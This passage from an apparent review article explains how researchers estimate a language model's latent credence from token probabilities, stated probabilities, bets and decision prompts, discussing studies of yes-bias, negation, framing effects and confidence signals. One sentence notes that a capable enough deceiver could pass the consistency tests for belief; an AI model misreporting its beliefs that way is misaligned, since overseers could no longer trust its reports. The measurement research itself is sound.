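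Even a correct intercept isn't enough if the loading also changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about whether an object was in the picture, the relation was approximately

log-odds with the sentence = 0.55 × log-odds without it − 1.05

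The unrelated sentence therefore lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.54. Adding back the 1.05 raises it only to 0.77, because the loading is still about half what it was.

### A claim and its negation

A researcher can also ask about the negation of each claim. If the language model's credence in a claim has log-odds f, and its credences in the claim and the negation add up to 1, its credence in the negation has log-odds −f. With a yes-bias of β in both questions, and ignoring noise, the log-odds of "Yes" are

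claim: y₊ = β + λf

negation: y₋ = β − λf

Adding the equations removes the belief, and subtracting them removes the bias:

(y₊ + y₋)/2 = β

(y₊ − y₋)/2 = λf

Suppose the model also gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 when asked whether the patient is free of kidney disease. The two log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Half their sum is 1.30, a strong yes-bias that would give "Yes" a probability of 0.79 for a claim at even odds. Half their difference is 0.896. If the loading is 1, the corrected credence is 0.71. If the loading is 0.5, the belief is 0.896/0.5 = 1.79 and the credence is 0.86. The two answers fix the zero but don't determine which credence is right, because they give only the product of the loading and the belief.

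The correction also depends on the scale. If we assume that the bias adds a constant to the probability instead of the log-odds, we average 0.90 and 1 − 0.60 and get 0.65.

If the loadings of the two questions differ, half the sum becomes β + (λ₊ − λ₋)f/2, so part of the belief counts as bias. This error is detectable because the apparent bias varies with the belief from case to case. Unequal biases are harder to detect because they add (β₊ − β₋)/2 to half the difference in every case, just as a shift in all the beliefs would.

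Li, He and Li (2026) put 480 such pairs to Qwen3.8-27B in *Beyond Calibration*. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text and the other asked whether it did not, so the two probabilities of "Yes" should add up to 1. The sum averaged 0.74 for token probabilities and 1.05 for stated probabilities. The model therefore leaned towards "No" in the first format and slightly towards "Yes" in the second.

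Each format can have its own intercept, so that difference is compatible with a single factor. But with a constant bias and equal loadings, all the errors in one format would have the same sign. The error in the sum of stated probabilities averaged 0.122 ignoring sign and 0.054 counting it, so over a quarter of the total error had the opposite sign to the average. Some of this may be rounding or noise. For token probabilities, the corresponding share was about 5%, but the size of the error varied between labels, averaging 0.48 for "entailment" (one sentence follows from another) and about 0.11 for the two labels that denote falsity.

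Some models also misread the negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models, which have had no training as assistants, on statements about cities and countries. A classifier that read the models' internal states separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly. The OLMo 2 base model's answers reflected this information only weakly, and Apertus's answers ranked false negated statements above true ones. For a model like Apertus, the negated question's loading has the wrong sign, so much of the belief ends up in the half-sum and looks like a yes-bias. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 did not make these mistakes.

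The wording of the negation matters too, since "Is it not probable that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that 25 of 29 models did better when the negation was a prefix, as in "improbable". Swapping the meanings of the answer words instead also causes problems. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found that when "No" was the word for a correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts scored 0.48 against the true labels, about the same as guessing, while Qwen2.5-14B's scored 0.80.

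### Reverse-worded questionnaire items

Psychologists have long used pairs of this kind to separate a trait from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. A neuroticism questionnaire, for example, contains both "I worry about things" and the reverse-worded "I keep my cool". According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), acquiescence amounts to about 10% in people, and the first study to look for it in language models found no consistent pattern.

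Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk. They used the same half-sum and half-difference, applied to each model's average answers to normal and reverse-worded items. If trait and bias are independent across models, then

cov(normal, reverse) = var(bias) − var(trait)

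The two averages correlate negatively across models if the models differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. On a 300-item personality inventory, the correlations for the five traits ranged from +0.61 to +0.81 across models and from −0.69 to −0.82 across about 21,000 people. Bias's share of the variance is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

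The bias was towards high answers in some models and low answers in others. It was smaller in proprietary models than in open ones, but still larger than in the average person. Misread negations don't explain it, because leaving out the reverse-worded items that contained a negation hardly changed the correlations.

The bias also made the questionnaires look more reliable than they were. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-worded items, coefficient alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. As the share of reverse-worded items approached half, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. A set of prompts in which "Yes" always means the disease is present has the same weakness if the bias varies from case to case.

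These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't apply to a single model's answers about factual claims, which Meyer and colleagues didn't test. Across one model's answers, a constant yes-bias shifts the zero but adds nothing to the variance. The share was also high partly because the models hardly differed in the traits, whereas one model's beliefs about clear truths and clear falsehoods should differ a lot. "I keep my cool" isn't the exact negation of "I worry about things", so a model could sincerely agree with both. A researcher studying credence has to measure each model's bias, since even its direction isn't predictable.

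Reverse wording doesn't guarantee a valid measure either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* derived five factors from a set of items, about half of them reverse-worded, but scores on those factors correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of the models' behavior.

### Stated probabilities

Assuming that the stated probability equals the latent belief on average fixes both the zero and the unit of the scale. Smolin and Wilder make this assumption by setting the mean of their beta distribution for stated probabilities equal to the latent belief, which amounts to an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1.

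The assumption is that the stated probabilities correctly report the model's beliefs, so comparing them with the facts can't test it. A model might report its beliefs accurately but be wrong about who is ill. It might also exaggerate, writing "95%" whenever its credence is 0.86. Anchoring the scale to those answers would set the credence at 0.95, and the other prompts would seem to understate it. The fit to the table of answers would be just as good, so it wouldn't reveal the exaggeration.

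The unit also depends on how a model rounds its probabilities. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen's 960 stated probabilities took only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. If Qwen had given 0.01 and 0.99 instead, those answers would have been more than 50% farther from even odds on the log-odds scale.

### Bets

When the prompts offer bets, the researcher assumes that the language model switches its answer at the nominal switching point. One bet then fixes one point on the scale, and a second bet with different odds fixes the unit.

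The two earlier bets have nominal switching points of 0.50 (an even bet) and 0.18, which are 1.52 apart in log-odds. Suppose the model's answers to the even bet are evenly split for patients whose "Yes" has a token probability of 0.84, and its answers to the other bet are evenly split for patients at 0.71. These token probabilities are 0.76 apart in log-odds, so the loading of the yes-or-no question is 0.76/1.52 = 0.50. The patient at 0.90 is 0.54 above 0.84 in log-odds, so the belief is 0.54/0.50, or about 1.07, and the credence is 0.74.

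A third bet can test whether the switching points lie on a straight line, but it can't detect a constant reluctance to lose. If an agent gives losses w times the weight of gains, it accepts a bet that wins W and loses L when

log-odds of credence > ln(L/W) + ln w

The extra term is the same for every bet. With w = 2, the agent accepts the even bet only above a credence of 0.67, and the other bet only above 0.31. A researcher who expected 0.50 and 0.18 would get the spacing between the bets right but put every belief 0.69 too low in log-odds. For this patient, the researcher would estimate a credence of 0.74 when the correct value would be 0.85.

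Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher belief to act when the same decision was presented as a bet, and they note that risk aversion could explain this. One remedy is to offer bets both for and against the disease. An agent that dislikes losses will be too cautious about both, so the zero is the midpoint between its two switching points at even odds. Like the negation method, this assumes that the bias is the same in both directions.

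### Known chances

The most direct way to find an intercept and a loading is to use cases where the credence should be obvious. A fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing a six, a 1/2 chance of showing an even number, and a 5/6 chance of showing anything but a six, or log-odds of −1.61, 0 and 1.61. Suppose the model's "Yes" probabilities for these are 0.62, 0.79 and 0.89, or log-odds of 0.5, 1.3 and 2.1. The intercept is then 1.3 and the loading is 1.6/3.2 = 0.5. If both also hold for kidney disease, the model's credence about the patient is 0.86.

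*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a similar regression. It varies the base rate in a problem over three values and regresses the log-odds of the model's answers on the log-odds of the base rate. The slope should be 1 because, by Bayes' theorem, the same evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the base rate.

Using known chances to fix the scale assumes that the intercept and loading are the same for dice as for diseases. This is doubtful, because Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections transferred badly between datasets, and Wang and colleagues found that one irrelevant sentence changed the loading substantially. The assumption is weakest for stated probabilities. A model that can calculate the chance of rolling a six and write "17%" may not report its credence in an uncertain diagnosis equally well. Questions closer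 to the real cases would be safer, such as whether a patient drawn at random from a ward of 100 has kidney disease when 30 of the patients do.

Logic can also supply a known average. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so coherent credences in the labels must average 1/3. Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.24 and its stated probabilities averaged 0.34. The stated probabilities were almost unbiased by this standard, but for the negated claims they averaged 0.71 when they should have averaged 0.67. This kind of average can't fix the unit, because a model that always answered 1/3 would match it perfectly.

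### Comparisons that need no anchor

The table extends the invented example to three patients. Their token probabilities of "Yes" are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the model's stated probabilities for them average 0.95, 0.88 and 0.70.

| Anchor | First patient | Second patient | Third patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability taken at face value | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Blank record at even odds, loading 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
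| Negation, loading 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Two bets | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Dice | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Stated probability correct on average | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Depending on the anchor, the model's credence that the second patient is ill falls above or below 0.5, and its credence for the third ranges from 0.08 to 0.70. Any claim that the model is overconfident, or that it should have accepted a particular bet, depends on which anchor is right. Using two anchors is therefore a useful check. If bets and dice gave the same credences, those credences could be wrong only if both anchors shared an error.

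Every row puts the patients in the same order, and in every row the gap in log-odds between the first two patients is 0.83 times the gap between the last two, apart from rounding. So without knowing the zero or the unit, a researcher can say that one piece of evidence moved the model's belief twice as far as another. A researcher who knows only the unit can also work out the size of each change in log-odds, which is enough to check whether the model gives a test result its proper weight. A researcher who knows only the zero can tell which claims the model gives a probability above one half.

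Comparing two language models is harder, because each fit has its own zero and unit. To say that one model is more confident than another about the same patient, we need an anchor that works equally well for both. Rankings of models can be more stable than their scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of twenty models on cultural values held up across roles and topics, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This is only an analogy, since those scores measure how often a model prefers one of two acceptable actions, not what it believes.

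The choice of zero and unit also does not affect how well the answers to some prompts predict the answers to others. A researcher can therefore test for a single latent belief before fixing the zero and unit.

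## One latent belief tested on sixteen prompts

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder published the most direct test so far of whether one latent belief can account for a language model's answers. They gave nine models sixteen prompts about each case, estimated one number per case from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others. The conditions they expected this number to meet come from earlier work by Wilder's group at Carnegie Mellon University. That work tested the narrower idea that the probability a model states could be the belief it acts on.

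### What a stated probability leaves out

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (also titled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*), consider an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, subject to some random noise. They don't specify the agent's preferences. The agent may be especially averse to missed diagnoses or to false alarms, and it may overweight small probabilities. If the stated probability is the agent's belief, two conditions still follow.

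The sufficiency condition requires that, among cases with the same stated probability, the model's action be unrelated to the truth. Suppose a language model states a 30% probability of illness for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses twenty of them as ill. If those twenty are ill more often than the other eighty, the model must have used information not reflected in the 30%.

The monotonicity condition requires that, with two actions, the chance of choosing a given one either only rises or only falls as the stated probability rises. This is lenient. Because the agent's preferences are unknown, a model that diagnosed illness *less* often as its stated probability of illness rose would also pass.

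Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient together as well as necessary. If a set of stated probabilities and actions meets both, an agent of this kind that believed the stated probabilities could have produced it. They add that passing is closer to failing to refute the belief than to proving it, because a capable enough deceiver would also pass. The conditions don't require the beliefs to obey the laws of probability. In a separate check, the models' stated probabilities often differed from the average of the probabilities they gave after learning one more fact about the patient, weighted by how likely each answer was.

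The experiment covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in infants, with 200 cases of each and five repetitions. GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout stated a probability in one conversation and, in another, either diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy or deferred the decision. Monotonicity mostly held. It clearly held in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and disease, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it. Sufficiency failed in all sixteen.

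The failures varied widely in size. Yamin and colleagues measured how much adding the action to the stated probability improved predictions of the patient's true condition. The squared error fell by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and by 15% for Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the sixteen combinations. In the blog post *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder takes the results to mean that strong models come close to meeting the conditions, and that describing them as having beliefs is useful, at least for simple tasks.

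Noise in the stated probability could produce the same failure. Suppose a model's credence that a patient is ill is 0.2 for half its patients and 0.6 for the other half, that both credences are accurate, and that it diagnoses illness exactly when its credence is 0.6. Suppose also that its stated probability is the wrong one of these two numbers a fifth of the time. Among patients with a stated probability of 0.6, 60% of those it diagnoses as ill are ill, compared with 20% of the others. So sufficiency fails even though one belief determines every diagnosis.

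When the models answered the same probability prompt repeatedly, their answers had a standard deviation of about 0.10. Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek that their answers would be scored by squared error changed those answers no more than repeating the prompt did, but it changed Llama's by about 0.22 on average. A latent variable model allows for such noise because it treats the stated probability as one more fallible indicator of the belief.

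### Sixteen answers about each case

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. In the first, the model judged whether a patient from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. The second came from transcripts of language models playing Werewolf, a game in which most players try to find out which of the others are secretly werewolves. The model under test saw what one innocent player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. The third came from social science experiments, and the model judged whether the average answer to a survey question was higher in condition A or condition B.

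The table shows the sixteen outputs in their kidney disease version.

| Type of prompt | Number | What the language model had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Verbal rating | 1 | One of five options, from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely" |
| Range | 1 | One of five ranges, from below 5.07% to 29.72% or higher |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
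| Instructed threshold | 4 | Whether to screen, if the rule is to screen at 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Instructed costs | 4 | Whether to screen, if a missed case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as a needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points or loses 1 |

The last three rows have the same threshold. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), and so is a screening if missing a case is r times as bad as screening needlessly. With r = 4, the model should switch at 20% in all three framings. In the other domains, the plain decision was whether to vote a player out in the final round or which condition to choose for a new experiment.

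Each model answered each prompt once per case, in a separate conversation, and every prompt included an instruction to reason first. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate item response model for each of the 27 combinations of language model and domain, with the stated probability as the anchor. They allowed only positive loadings, so a higher latent belief always makes positive decisions and higher ratings more likely.

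The restriction to rising curves is essential because, with response functions of any shape, one latent number would fit every possible set of decisions, including those of a model that answered at random. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and each could be assigned its own number between 0 and 1. Wilder similarly points out that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. Rising curves also rule out the perverse case that passes the monotonicity test, in which the model acts less often the more likely it considers the disease.

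### Predicting decisions from reports

Smolin and Wilder used about 80% of the cases to fit the parameters and choose when to stop fitting. For each of the remaining hundred or so, they estimated the latent belief from the three reports alone (the stated probability, the rating and the range) and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they did the reverse, estimating the belief from the decisions alone and predicting the reports.

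They scored the predictions in two ways. Among pairs of cases with different answers to a prompt, the concordance index is the fraction that the prediction ranks in the correct order, so guessing scores 0.5. R² compares the prediction's squared error with the squared error from always predicting the prompt's average answer. An R² of 70% means the prediction's error is 30% as large.

For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.80 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed the models' ranking on a general index of capability. As the latent belief rose, weak models became only slightly more likely to act, while strong models came closer to switching sharply from never acting to always acting.

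These scores depend on both how well one belief accounts for the answers and how noisy the answers are. Suppose a model's belief alone determines its probability of accepting a bet, which is 0.8 for half the cases and 0.2 for the other half. Even predictions made from its exact belief would reach a concordance of only 0.80 and an R² of 36%. Since each model answered each prompt only once per case, the data can't show whether a weak model lacks a single belief or has one that it expresses erratically. Smolin and Wilder say in one place that early models may not be usefully viewed as having beliefs, but in another that even less capable models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief.

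A harder test was to predict answers to prompts of a kind absent from the fit. For this they replaced the separate parameters of the twelve instructed decisions and bets with two shared ones:

P(Yes) = σ(α + β(f − t))

where f is the log-odds of the latent belief and t is that of the nominal threshold. With α = 0 and β = 4, for example, a model whose credence is 0.30 acts with probability 0.90 when the threshold is 20% and 0.35 when it is 33.3%. The formula makes the same prediction whether the prompt states a threshold, a ratio of costs or a bet, so parameters from two of these framings can predict the third.

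Smolin and Wilder tested the formula on a new framing, on a new domain, and on both at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 60% to 80%. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models. The results were similar when they estimated the belief from the three reports alone, except that R² was lower when Werewolf was the new domain.

This transfer is stronger evidence than the first set of predictions, because a curve fitted separately to each prompt can match any quirk of that prompt as long as the answers still rise with the belief. The formula has only two parameters for all framings and can't adjust to each one, so its success means that the strongest models treated a threshold, a cost ratio and a bet as nearly the same decision.

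A researcher who only wants to know which cases a strong model treats as more likely can usually just ask it for a probability. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the stated probability alone with predictions from all the other answers, measuring both by how far concordance exceeded 0.5. If concordance were 0.90 for the stated probability and 0.94 for the other answers, for instance, the stated probability would recover 0.40/0.44, or 91%, of the performance. The actual figure was more than 90% in the best models and considerably less in weak ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low, because concordance depends only on order.

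### Where the models switched

The fitted switching points do concern levels. Smolin and Wilder plotted them against the nominal thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's points were closest to these thresholds. The weaker models' points were further away and also varied with the framing; for example, these models were reluctant to bet. Such framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

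The framing effects are a safer finding than the departures from the nominal thresholds, because they depend less on the anchor. If a model's stated log-odds were twice those of its credence, it would seem to switch at 0.20 even if it switched at a credence of 1/3, as instructed. But if it switches at different points for a bet and an instruction with the same nominal threshold, those points will differ on any increasing scale.

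A framing effect is also compatible with a single factor, because each framing can have its own intercept. One latent belief can then predict all the answers, even though no expected-value maximizer would give them. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models may have degrees of belief that are not held directly as probabilities. This conclusion fits their data but weakens the claim that such a model has a *credence*, which is by definition a number that can be compared with betting odds.

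Another study from the same group gives reason for caution about instructed costs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a model's stated probability as its belief and estimated which ratio of costs (of missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals) best explained its decisions. All the models had trouble describing the costs implied by their own decisions and adopting costs that a prompt specified. These were the same models as in the sufficiency study, older than GPT-5.6, and they could also defer, so the results don't contradict the good performance of GPT-5.6 Terra. But they show that a nominal threshold can't be used in place of a fitted one until someone has checked the model in question.

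### The model's belief or the conversation's

The model generated separate reasoning before each of its sixteen answers about a patient. The latent belief in the main analysis is whatever those pieces of reasoning had in common. It belongs to the model (one set of weights) rather than to an instance (the model together with the text of one conversation).

In the branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning, using 30 cases per domain. About half the variance in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 0.10, differences in reasoning alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07.

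In a second version of the experiment, the researchers used twenty pieces of reasoning per case and put all sixteen prompts after each one. They then predicted decisions from reports, and reports from decisions, using answers that followed either the same piece of reasoning or a different one about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, so conversations with the same model tend to share a belief. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted better, sometimes much better.

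That advantage may have arisen because the reasoning changed what the instance believed, or because the later answers repeated a verdict already in the text. The first prompt asked for reasoning about how likely the disease was but didn't require a number, and a model that had written "the risk is low" could easily stay consistent with those words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because in both the text carries the opinion into the later answers. A test could remove the concluding sentences from the reasoning before asking the sixteen questions.

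Wilder also raises the possibility that different personas of one model hold different beliefs, which would make the model more like a platform for several agents. The branching experiment did not vary the persona. A researcher therefore has to decide whose belief to measure. Averaging over fresh conversations estimates the model's belief, but treats as noise what may be a settled opinion within each conversation.

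### What accurate prediction can hide

Good predictions do not establish local independence. Suppose the latent belief accounts for 70% of the variance in each of the thirteen decisions. The other 30% might be independent noise, or it might be a general willingness to act that varies from case to case and affects all thirteen decisions equally. Knowing the belief exactly would let us predict the decisions with an R² of 70% either way. But with the belief held fixed, the correlations between decisions would be zero in the first situation and perfect in the second.

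Predicting reports from decisions is a more sensitive way to distinguish independent noise from a shared bias. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of thirteen decisions would measure the belief with a reliability of 0.97 if their noise were independent, but only 0.70 if they all shared the same bias. Smolin and Wilder made predictions in this direction but did not publish the accuracy that local independence would imply, so readers have nothing to compare the result with.

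Their best evidence against a second factor comes from refitting all 27 combinations with two latent variables instead of one, and again with flexible rising curves instead of logistic ones. When they predicted each output from the other fifteen, both alternatives had nearly the same accuracy as the simple model. If the decisions shared a large bias that the reports lacked, one latent variable could not have fit both, and adding a second should have improved the predictions.

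This check could easily miss smaller violations. A bias that affected only the four bets and made up 10% of the variance in each could raise their R² by at most 0.10, or 0.025 on average over all sixteen outputs. With about a hundred test cases, such a gain would be hard to distinguish from chance. Tests for residual correlations between pairs of prompts would detect it, but Smolin and Wilder do not report any. Their sixteen columns would be well suited to such tests because every framing has four versions. The predictions also don't show what the common factor is, and it could just be the evidence in each case.

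They did run a version of the sufficiency test on the latent belief. For highly capable models, the remaining dependence between decision and truth was below 5% of the frequency of the event. In the kidney data, where 18% of the patients had the disease, learning the model's decision would therefore change an observer's probability of disease by less than two percentage points on average. This looks better than the results for stated probabilities alone, as it should if noise in those probabilities caused part of the earlier failure. But the language models, tasks and statistic were different. The estimate of the belief also used the decision being tested, which may have distorted the result.

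The range of thresholds is a clearer limitation. An obedient model should switch its answer to all twelve instructed decisions and bets at a credence of one third or lower, so only the reports and the plain decision can distinguish its credences above that level. This matters less in the kidney data, where high probabilities are rare, than in Werewolf, where nearly half of the players in question were werewolves. The study therefore gives good evidence that strong models act consistently on low and moderate beliefs, but much less evidence about whether they act differently at a credence of 0.60 than at 0.95.

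All sixteen prompts also let the model reason before it gives a written answer. None uses a token probability or asks for an immediate verdict, and earlier sections treated such differences in method as a source of disagreement. The single factor therefore covers answers given as a number, on two rating scales and under three framings of a decision, but not the full range of methods researchers use to measure a model's confidence.

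The loss of data is less serious. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all sixteen answers were readable. Under this rule, Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases and 20% of its forecasting cases, and Gemma 3 4B lost 19% of its Werewolf cases. An error rate of 3% per answer is enough to lose more than a third of the cases, because 0.97 to the sixteenth power is 0.61. If these models gave more unreadable answers on long or confusing transcripts, their scores describe the easier cases. The two GPT-5.6 models lost less than 1% in every domain, so the main finding doesn't depend on the rule. The statistical model could also have used the incomplete cases by leaving the missing answers out of the likelihood.

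The GPT-5.6 models are no longer the strongest available, and the sample included no Claude or Gemini model. If the trend with capability continues, a single belief should fit newer models' answers at least as well, but nobody has published a test of this.

### A follow-up with higher thresholds

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the study or published a detailed reply. The closest thing to a replication is *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, which Wilder co-authored and which appeared in October. It fills two of the gaps, because its thresholds run from 0.09 to 0.91 and it compares immediate answers with reasoned ones, but it doesn't fit a latent variable. Six open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters first gave a probability based on the evidence alone, in 200 cases from 20 datasets. In a new conversation, they received the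 same evidence with payoffs added, gave a probability again and chose an action.

Without reasoning, a quarter to a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in its own answer, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. With reasoning, the share fell to between 5% and 8% in three models, including the two largest, but was still 15% or more in the other three. The coherence that Smolin and Wilder found may therefore depend partly on the instruction to reason first, at least in small models.

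The other result is harder to reconcile with a single latent belief. The stated probabilities changed once the payoffs appeared, by 0.10 to 0.27 more than sampling noise would explain, although the payoffs are not evidence about whether the event will occur. In a table like Smolin and Wilder's, where the decision prompts record no probability, a belief that rose by the same amount in log-odds whenever a bet was offered would be indistinguishable from a lower switching point. If the change differed from case to case, it would look like noise, or like a second factor if several prompts shared it.

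Training reduced both problems. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own initial probabilities, paired with the actions that would follow from them. In the version without reasoning, this made every model more consistent, including on datasets not used in training, though contradictions remained common (16% to 43%) when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form. Training on a particular kind of decision can therefore make a model fit one latent belief well, but the fit may not extend to decisions described in other ways.

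## When confidence prompts disagree

A month after Smolin and Wilder reported that one latent belief predicts most of a strong model's answers, another study found little agreement between confidence prompts. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of six sets, three of factual recall and three of mathematics. One prompt asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Another offered five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". A third let the model answer or pass, and scored a correct answer 1 point, a wrong one -2 and a pass 0, so an agent maximizing expected points should answer only if its credence is above 2/3.

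All three rank correlations fell far below the preset minimum of 0.60.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Percentage and label | 0.126 |
| Percentage and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Their product is negative, which rules out a single factor. The labels agreed better with the decision to pass than with the percentages, so the disagreement isn't simply between reports and decisions. The percentages differ most from the other measures, and 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions where they stated 90 or more, even though answering at a credence of 0.90 earns 0.7 points on average.

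### How to read a low correlation

Two prompts can correlate weakly because their answers are noisy, because most answers to one of them are at the top of the scale (a ceiling effect), because their response curves have different shapes, or because they measure different things. Only the last explanation is evidence against the model having a single credence.

A standard correction removes the effect of noise:

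corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the observed correlation is 0.25 and the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.25 / √0.20 = 0.56. Reliability here means agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt, so the corrected value estimates how strongly the two prompts would correlate if a researcher averaged each one's answers over unlimited repetitions. Those averages would share about 31% of their variance, so noise would explain much but not all of the disagreement.

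The correction needs repeated answers, but Ghosh, Kumar and Garg collected only one percentage per model and question. Using a reliability from another study is risky because reliability can differ greatly between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered survey questions ten times in the role of each respondent. The reliability of a single answer was 0.60 and 0.77 on two items for GPT-5.4-mini, but at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. If both measures have a reliability of 0.60, the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.42, but if both have a reliability of 0.97, it raises it only to 0.26. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) includes three questionnaire items that 50 models answered twice. The two answers matched in 70.5% of pairs and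 correlated at 0.55, although that correlation is across models, not across one model's cases.

The repeated answers also have to be sampled at random from the model's output distribution. If the software always picks the most probable next token, repeated answers should be identical, so both reliabilities are 1 and the correction changes nothing.

A ceiling can lower the correlation in a way that this correction can't repair. Suppose that one belief determined both the percentages and the decisions to pass, with no noise, and that the percentages are grouped into just two levels, below 90 and 90 or above. The models would then pass on all 1,879 questions in the lower group, and on the 26.8% of the upper group where their belief was weakest. The correlation between the two answers would be 0.50, which is below the preset minimum. Because both reliabilities would be 1, the correction would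 leave it at 0.50, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the prompts measure largely different things. The real percentages had more than two levels, so the highest correlation they could reach may be above 0.50. At an extreme ceiling, the reliability itself is hard to estimate. If 98 of 100 answers are "100%", the estimate depends almost entirely on the other two.

Differences in response curves usually lower the correlation between prompts less. For example, if four cases have token probabilities of 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 and stated probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the relation is strongly curved, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.87. The rank correlation is 1, because any rising curve keeps the cases in the same order. So differences in response curves can't explain the results from the Qwen models, except through ties.

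Noise, ceilings and rising curves can pull a positive correlation towards zero but not past it, so they don't explain the correlation of −0.069 (95% interval −0.111 to −0.030). Pooling results from different models could explain it. Suppose one model states about 95% on every question and often passes, while another states about 85% and rarely passes. The pooled correlation would then be negative even if higher confidence went with fewer passes within each model. The published figures combine five models and six question sets, so they can't rule this out.

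### Verbal, sampled and internal signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg also compared the five labels with two signals that don't require the model to describe its confidence. For the sampled signal, they drew ten answers to each question and measured how far the answers agreed in meaning. For the internal signal, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the ten answers would disagree more than usual. The probe uses the network's internal state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

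The verbal signal was almost unrelated to the internal one, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086. The sampled and internal signals agreed moderately in most combinations of model and question set, partly because the probe was trained to predict the sampled signal. In nine of the eleven factual-recall combinations where the probe was usable, it did no better at the earliest informative layer than a classifier given only the words of the question. The agreement may therefore partly reflect surface features of the questions, such as topics that tend to produce scattered answers.

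After the researchers recalibrated each signal separately for each combination, the correlation rose from 0.086 to 0.83. The increase is mostly an artefact. If a model gets 80% of one question set right and 10% of another, recalibration moves both signals towards 0.8 on the first set and towards 0.1 on the second. The signals then correlate strongly across the two sets even if they are unrelated within each.

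A fairer comparison uses the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available, although these come from only 10 of the 30 combinations. Resolution, which is high when answers with different levels of confidence differ greatly in accuracy, was 0.064 for the sampled signal, 0.052 for the internal one and 0.032 for the verbal one. The verbal signal still had the smallest calibration error, because after recalibration it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations, it never exceeded 0.50. So the labels contained less information than the other signals about which answers were right. Noise or coarse labels could explain this as easily as a separate kind of confidence could. The 7-billion-parameter base model, for example, used essentially two of the five labels.

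### Better agreement between similar prompts

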